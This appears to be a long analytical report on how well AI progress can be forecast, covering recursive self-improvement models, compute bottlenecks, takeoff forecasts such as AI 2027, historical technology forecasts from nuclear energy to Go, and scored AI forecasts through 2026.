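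A few months later, Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, not threefold, which would raise *r* a lot. However, much of that progress seems to have come from methods that help mainly in larger training runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The measured progress could therefore have come largely from companies buying more computers, in which case more research alone couldn't reproduce it. Ho leans against an explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

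### Feedback before full automation

People still do much of the work at AI companies, so feedback is weaker today than in the example. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three numbers: the return to research, the extra research effort that a more capable model supplies, and the extra capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with fixed staff and computing power.

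They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they put the third number at about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

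Changing one input reverses this result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and 9% is already above it. In a July METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain of all, and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

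The same model implies that forecasting errors start to grow before AI does all the research. Call the strength of the feedback *G*. As long as *G* is below 1, steady growth in staff and computing power for research eventually produces

1/(1 − *G*)

times as much algorithmic progress as it would without feedback. Mistaking a *G* of 0.1 for 0.2 hardly matters, because the multiplier only rises from 1.1 to 1.25. Mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10. At 9% per point, *G* is about 0.6. The last part of the approach would therefore be much harder to forecast than the earlier years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed when they marked the end of 2026 as the point where their uncertainty increased.

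It might also be hard to tell when *G* passes 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the process to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that has to exceed 1 before improvements build on each other from one generation of models to the next. When the number is only just above 1, improvements build so slowly that progress looks like ordinary acceleration. Heavy spending can also produce fast progress while the number is below 1.

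Burtsev also shows that several companies can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone, because each company's discoveries help the others. An auditor who examined the companies separately could miss this.

### What could stop the loop

The most disputed limit is computing power. AI researchers need it to test ideas, so a million automated researchers may make little progress if they have to wait for the same machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how four AI companies divided their spending between people and computers as relative prices changed, to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. This elasticity is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and below 1 if the scarcer input limits progress.

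When Whitfill and Wu used raw computing power as the input, their estimate was 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers can't substitute for experiments at all, making an explosion implausible. Both estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations, so whether an explosion is plausible depends on which definition of the input is right. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, and if that ratio changed much over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

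Even if computing power is a real bottleneck, AI software progress might still speed up enormously. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a standard formula in which computing power is a fairly strict limit, and calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. A reader objected in the comments that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive as an objection to the simple formula, but less persuasive if the scarce input is large experiments.

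Diminishing returns could also end an acceleration early. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far mostly taken the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues describe the "growth spurts" that might result. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that part free, training becomes only twice as efficient, and progress stalls until someone improves the other part.

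Limits like these stop small errors from growing without end, which should make the aftermath easier to predict if forecasters know where the limits are. But Forethought's guess for how far software could improve after full automation before reaching its limits ranges from 6 to 16 powers of ten. A short spurt would also look much like the start of a long explosion until the spurt ended.

Forethought's overall forecast is correspondingly wide, with about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at about 50% (*I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*).

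### Dates and takeoffs in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, covers both the approach to transformative AI and what comes after it, so it allows a rough comparison of the two. The model first predicts when full coding automation will arrive, defined as the point where a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It then simulates takeoff, in which AI also gets better at choosing which research to do and each improvement speeds up the next.

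The original version predicted when coding would be automated by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the level full automation would need. Lifland set that level at about 125 years of human work. A physicist who commented on the model thought one month might be enough. These guesses differ 1,500-fold, or about ten and a half doublings. If the horizon doubled every six months, it would reach the two levels about five years apart.

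The group expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The physicist replied that any finite system has a finite horizon. If the group is right, the two dates are closer together, for the same reason that dates get closer together when *r* is above 1.

The 2026 version of the model can also use how much AI speeds up programmers, or the revenue of AI companies. With one author's settings, it gave a 70% chance of coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The author thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A much simpler version by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Although this is a different milestone, the result suggests that the dates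 don't depend on the model's finer details.

The length of takeoff is proportionally much less certain. The same author adjusted the model's takeoffs by hand, sometimes lengthening those shorter than six months and sometimes capping the long ones at two, five or ten years. These adjustments allow at least a twentyfold range.

Burtsev's model has the same pattern. When he raises the feedback strength from zero to the highest value he tries, the time until AGI falls from 24 years to 4.5, a factor of about five. The time from AGI to superintelligence falls from 72 years to about five months, a factor of 160. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts.

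AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* shows how quickly the uncertainty can build up. It is an older forecast, to which the group added a disclaimer in December 2025, and it starts from superhuman coding in March 2027:

| Milestone | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

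The range grows from one year to about seven, and then to more than seventy. The median dates are only four or five months apart, so longer lead times can't explain much of the widening.

Most of that widening comes from how the group made the forecast. For each step, it estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. For the last step, it estimated 95 years of human work, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. Even if AI made research 250 times faster, a million years of work would take 4,000 years. The widening mostly reflects the group's uncertainty about how hard the remaining research is, so it is weak evidence that takeoff is harder to predict than the date it begins. Nobody can check the group's estimates of that difficulty against data until AI systems have done some of the research.

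## What was foreseen before and after earlier technological breakthroughs

We can check forecasts about earlier breakthroughs against what happened, and compare how well people predicted a technology's arrival with how well they predicted its consequences.

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September 1933 and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942, a little over nine years later. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Niels Bohr also thought large-scale atomic energy was a remote prospect, and Albert Einstein compared it to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

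Rutherford's mistake was smaller than it now looks. His speech was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons, which never became a practical source of power. Szilard had his idea more than five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers reactors. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog asks whether people in 1933 should have taken Szilard more seriously, but an informed outsider had little reason to.

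*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a post on LessWrong, adds that Rutherford's confidence irritated Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. The post treats this as a partial excuse. A reader replied, rightly it seems, that it only shows how unpredictable technology is, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen his effect on Szilard either.

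Enrico Fermi's doubts came later, in 1939, when physicists already knew about fission. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" when asked about chain reactions, then explained that he meant they were a remote possibility, and then put the chance at 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first reactor. His 10% may still have been reasonable, but anyone who heard only "remote possibility" would have prepared for something much less likely.

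Most people could not follow the approach to the atomic bomb because the work was secret. Harry Truman learned about the bomb only when he became president, less than four months before the United States used it.

Some people predicted the consequences much better. H. G. Wells described industrial atomic energy and atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard had read. In June 1945 Szilard and six other scientists on the bomb project warned the US government that using the bomb could start an arms race and that Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

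But after 1945, many forecasts went badly wrong. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission expected electricity "too cheap to meter". Lorenz and Wright, in *When trying to predict the future, watch for 'dog poop'*, quote two businessmen from 1955. One promised home reactors that would run for six years on $300 of fuel, and the other expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within about ten years. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, but no country used one in war during that decade.

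### Flight

Wilbur Wright is often quoted as saying in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The only evidence is a 1908 speech in which he recalled saying it to Orville. *Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests that he may have invented the story, misremembered it, or just been venting his frustration.

In October 1903, after a flying machine built by a rival of the Wright brothers crashed, the *New York Times* suggested that a working one might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The Wrights flew about ten weeks later. However, the newspaper was judging from the rival's failure and knew little about the Wrights' tests.

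Once planes existed, informed people overestimated how much they would change war. Orville Wright recalled in 1917 that he and Wilbur had thought their invention would make further wars practically impossible. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted instead that bombers would terrorise cities and make armies and navies much less relevant, according to War on the Rocks' *The Futures Problem*. The article argues that air power has rarely been decisive on its own, and that even the planes that dropped atomic bombs on Japan flew from islands that troops had captured from the sea. Wright and Douhet both correctly expected planes to fly over the enemy's lines, but this told them very little about how armies and governments would respond.

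### Computers

The best-known successful technology forecast predicted the level a technology would reach, not the date of a breakthrough. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, and in 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. The forecasting firm TFI charts three decades of remarkably regular progress in transistors. It also mentions that Intel and other chip makers used such extrapolations to set their research goals, so the forecast was accurate partly because companies worked to make it true.

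Forecasts of what computers would do to society were less reliable. In 1964 a group of American intellectuals warned President Johnson that computers and automation were breaking the link between income and jobs. Five years later, US unemployment was down to 3.5%. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of forecasts about factories and found errors in both directions. Systems for integrating whole factories disappointed in the 1980s, while companies adopted the internet much faster than expected in the 1990s. Forecasts sometimes fail because people don't want a technology that works. *The future is not what it used to be*, by the economist John Kay (1998), gives the example of automated grocery stores, which forecasters in the 1960s had expected.

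Moore is a partial exception. In the same 1965 article, he predicted that cheaper chips would lead to home computers and portable communication devices. But foreseeing uses for a cheap chip is easier than foreseeing how billions of people with portable devices would behave.

We can't use computing to test whether foresight fails at a threshold, because computing never had a single threshold. Forecasters could extrapolate progress in chips equally well before and after the first personal computers. They had trouble predicting social effects because those are harder to predict, whether before or after a breakthrough.

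### Go

The board game Go did have a clear threshold. In 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional, but only with a head start of four stones. Its creator, Rémi Coulom, guessed that programs might need another ten years to win without one. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 less than two years later.

Lee had much better information than Coulom. He knew that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 in October 2015, and he still expected to lose at most one game in March 2016. His evidence was out of date after only five months because AlphaGo had kept improving.

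The aftermath was milder. Lee retired in 2019, saying that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat, but professional Go carried on. Players now study with Go programs, and their moves have improved. In 2023, an American amateur unexpectedly won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by using a weakness that another program had discovered.

Go shows that a human profession can survive superhuman machines, but games are an unusually favourable case. Spectators want to watch people play, and tournament rules can exclude machines in a way that few other professions can.

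### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the most recent case, and AI reached the threshold there within months. The mathematician Terence Tao made the best early forecast, predicting in 2023 that AI could become a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes this prediction as accurate.

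Other people made much shorter-range predictions and did worse. In December 2025 the blogger dsleo (2025) mocked AI evangelists for announcing AGI whenever a model solved another problem. In March 2026 a PhD student, seewoo5 (2026), in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, told other young mathematicians "Do not worry too much", but warned that later readers might find the advice out of date. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, describes how quickly such judgments became outdated that summer. Seven weeks earlier, mathematicians were saying that AI could carry out research but not choose its direction.

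Some early worries also now look justified. In February a young reader wrote to Computational Complexity, the blog that published *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), fearing that AI would make researchers useless "sooner rather than later". Someone choosing quotations afterwards could make it look as if mathematicians had foreseen the change or missed it.

By September there was much less disagreement about what AI could do. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They disputed whether solving famous problems is a good goal, since they see it as only a proxy for understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) records mathematicians discussing what they value about their subject at their July congress.

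Tao's forecast was right about the models' ability but didn't specify what "coauthor" would mean. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Someone who knew in 2023 exactly how good the models would be couldn't have predicted from that alone whose names would be on the papers.

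Mathematicians differ on how AI affects their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. By contrast, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his stage of career. He uses it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams.

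The survey measures what young mathematicians expect, not how many will leave, and they may be as wrong about the next few years as others were about the last few months. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* explains why the outcome is hard to predict. AI could cut the number of jobs while making mathematicians' insistence on rigorous proof more important than ever, or it could leave the jobs but remove much of the substance of the work. Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than people can review them, and thinks mathematicians will have a lasting role in deciding which results matter.

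### Which cases people remember

Most of these stories are famous because the outcome was surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters are surprised. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord both rely on the same few examples. If experts had confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies and been right 99% of the time, there would still be ten failures to cite.

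Kokotajlo defended the examples in a comment on the post, arguing that if there have been only about 100 really important technologies, and nuclear weapons and planes are two of them, then at least 2% caught nearly everyone by surprise. This is a fair point, but 2% is a very low minimum.

People also remember failed forecasts of consequences selectively. They remember the prediction of nuclear vacuum cleaners because it is funny. The man who made it ran a vacuum cleaner company, so he had reasons to make it whether or not it was accurate.

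Some researchers have tried to choose forecasters regardless of whether they were right. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a project to score the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The programmer Dan Luu instead started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record much more harshly. The result evidently depends a lot on whose predictions you score and how generously.

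### How often long-range forecasts come true

In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated the list and judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) points out that Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, so they were hugely overconfident.

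About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already under way in computers and communication by 1967. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

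Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar pattern in 81 forecasts from the 1990s about 2020. Army scientists rated the forecasts 76% accurate on average, with 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles.

Different scoring rules may explain why these figures look inconsistent with those in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Kott and Perconti report that in this earlier work, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the lead time. Kott and Perconti counted it as right if a working system existed anywhere by 2020. If someone in 1995 predicted a weapon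 for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would call this a success and Fye and colleagues a failure.

It seems much easier to predict whether a technology will arrive than when. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. But Kott and Perconti's test has a serious gap because it leaves out important technologies that nobody predicted.

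Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The success rate barely changed with lead time, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer forecasts. But Mullins used the same 30% rule as Fye and colleagues, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, and a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine. A constant success rate under this rule suggests that errors in dates grew roughly in proportion to lead time.

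Mullins also compared subjects:

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 19% |

People predicted technology about twice as well as the economy. This could be partly because economic forecasters often used scenario exercises, which did worse than extending trends. But if the economic forecasts had succeeded as often as the average forecast made by the same methods, about 35% of them would have been correct, which is more than actually were. So the economy itself seems harder to predict. But demographic forecasts did slightly better than technological ones, so social change isn't always harder to predict than technology.

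All of these rates are hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains that old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and that researchers usually have no simple baseline to compare them with. Many forecasts are also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they would have to be.

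Most of these studies don't separate a technology's arrival from its consequences. Kott and Perconti left the consequences out because the use of a weapon depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared the two, using predictions by Americans. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all.

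The success rate also varied a lot by field. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* gives Wise's figures, which range from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%.

Wise's result is the most direct historical evidence that a technology's effects are harder to predict than its arrival. But the people he studied were predicting the effects of technologies that mostly didn't exist yet, so they usually had to look further ahead to predict the effects than to predict the arrival. That may explain some or all of the difference in accuracy.

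## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress so far

Wise's comparison of technologies with their effects mixed different lead times. A survey by the website AI Digest avoids this problem. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to predict AI test scores and some of AI's effects on the world, all for the end of 2025. It had 421 respondents, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

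| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
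| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the forecasters predicted only about half of the companies' actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue and public concern, only 65% did. However, everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the roughly nine hundred ranges are closer to seven independent tests.

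### Test scores and effects in the world

The most impressive result in the table was partly luck, because the errors of two groups of forecasters happened to cancel. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30 points too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 beat that forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began. The median forecast from people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

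Cybench doesn't fit the pattern either. Forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, and the models gained 47. Forecasters guessed too low partly because many of them thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring more scrutiny. So part of their error was about what companies would publish rather than what the models could do.

Forecasts of percentage scores also have limited room for error, because no score can pass 100%, while revenue has no ceiling. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the true figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual result of about 4.8-fold growth. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate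 from.

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always guessing 50%. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

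The survey is some evidence that technology is easier to predict than its effects, even at the same lead time, but seven questions and a few company ratings from a single year aren't enough to establish this.

The respondents were also far from typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. We would expect such a group to forecast well in a year of fast progress, but those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when such machines will arrive.

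### Superforecasters and specialists

People who expected slower progress did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and the others superforecasters, who have excellent records on political and economic questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

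| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. They weren't simply pessimistic about technology, because both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

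Across all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which simple rules predict well. But the result is also a reason to doubt that expert judgment adds much to a trend line.

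The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast on one set of the benchmark's problems.

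Forecasters made similar mistakes before ChatGPT became famous. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that people had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. AI researchers did better in a survey from the 2010s, in which Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" on the whole.

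### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* included enough numbers and dates for people to check it as events unfolded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

To get this figure, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The group then sorted the quantities into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.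 That choice is reasonable, but the headline figure depends heavily on the method.

Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' own model, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

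The qualitative grades are less impressive than they sound, since some of the predictions were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the scenario's account of how companies train models was already true when they published it. They also clearly overestimated the leading American company's advantage. They expected it to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the lead at zero to two months.

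*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a check of the scenario by other people, found that nearly everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The scenario came out in early April, so five months of predicted progress took six. That is a pace of about 83%, compared with the 65% above.

A critic on the website Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. The group also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and later estimated that the actual speed-up was only 17% of its prediction. Part of this gap arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, the starting point for the prediction.

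In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the overall pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). By November, they thought AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. By their estimate, AI's contribution to AI research, the quantity that matters most for when a takeoff might start, had gone from furthest behind schedule to ahead of it.

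### The first results for 2026

Forecasts of AI progress for 2026 have so far mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and those of other members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

- **FrontierMath:** Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.
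- **80% time horizon:** Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026. AI reached it in April.
- **Revenue:** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
- **Economy:** Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

The FrontierMath result makes the AI Digest survey's success look much less general. People who followed AI closely predicted about the right score for the end of 2025. More than half a year later, a panel that included specialists expected a score below that even at the end of 2026. Benchmark scores may therefore be predictable only to people who already have roughly the right view of the trend, and it is hard to know in advance who they are.

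The 2026 results also partly reverse the pattern of 2025, since forecasters were right about the economy and wrong about the benchmarks. But predicting that a large economy won't change much in a year or so is one of the easiest forecasts to make.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

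Ajeya Cotra's forecasts did better. In January 2026, she chose five areas and named an easier task in each that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored them in mid-August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: finish a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old | Not done: match a top player at a newer strategy game |
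| Logistics | Unclear: organise a child's birthday party | Far off: organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Close: a coherent four-minute film | Not done: a film that could pass for a festival entry |
| Game design | Probably done: a passable two-hour story game | Not done: a very good ten-hour one |
| Mathematics | Done: solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Arguable: write a paper for a top journal |

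Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had completed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, so her forecasts may turn out to be well calibrated. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, but AI was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding, which requires months of reliable dealings with other people.

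The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The latest batch had the lowest share of hits, with two out of ten.

An analysis of the earlier predictions found that those about industry were the most accurate, scoring 75% with half credit for partly correct predictions. Those about geopolitics and investment were the least accurate, scoring 38% each, though there were only four of each. This again suggests that AI itself is easier to predict than how governments and investors respond to it. The predictions don't include probabilities, so we can't check their calibration, and the report's team grades its own predictions.

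Many of the missed predictions came true later. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. This didn't happen within a year, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

The same problem makes it hard to judge the heads of AI companies. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, and says that if they predicted something in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. The website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five public predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd gives credit for predictions that come true a year late, but the ledger doesn't. The ledger also selects the most prominent predictions,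 which are presumably bolder than most.

### Dates that move by years

Forecasts of when AI will reach a major threshold have been much less stable than the benchmark scores might suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish regular estimates of when AI will fully automate coding. Their median dates changed as follows during 2026:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of the year | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
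| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

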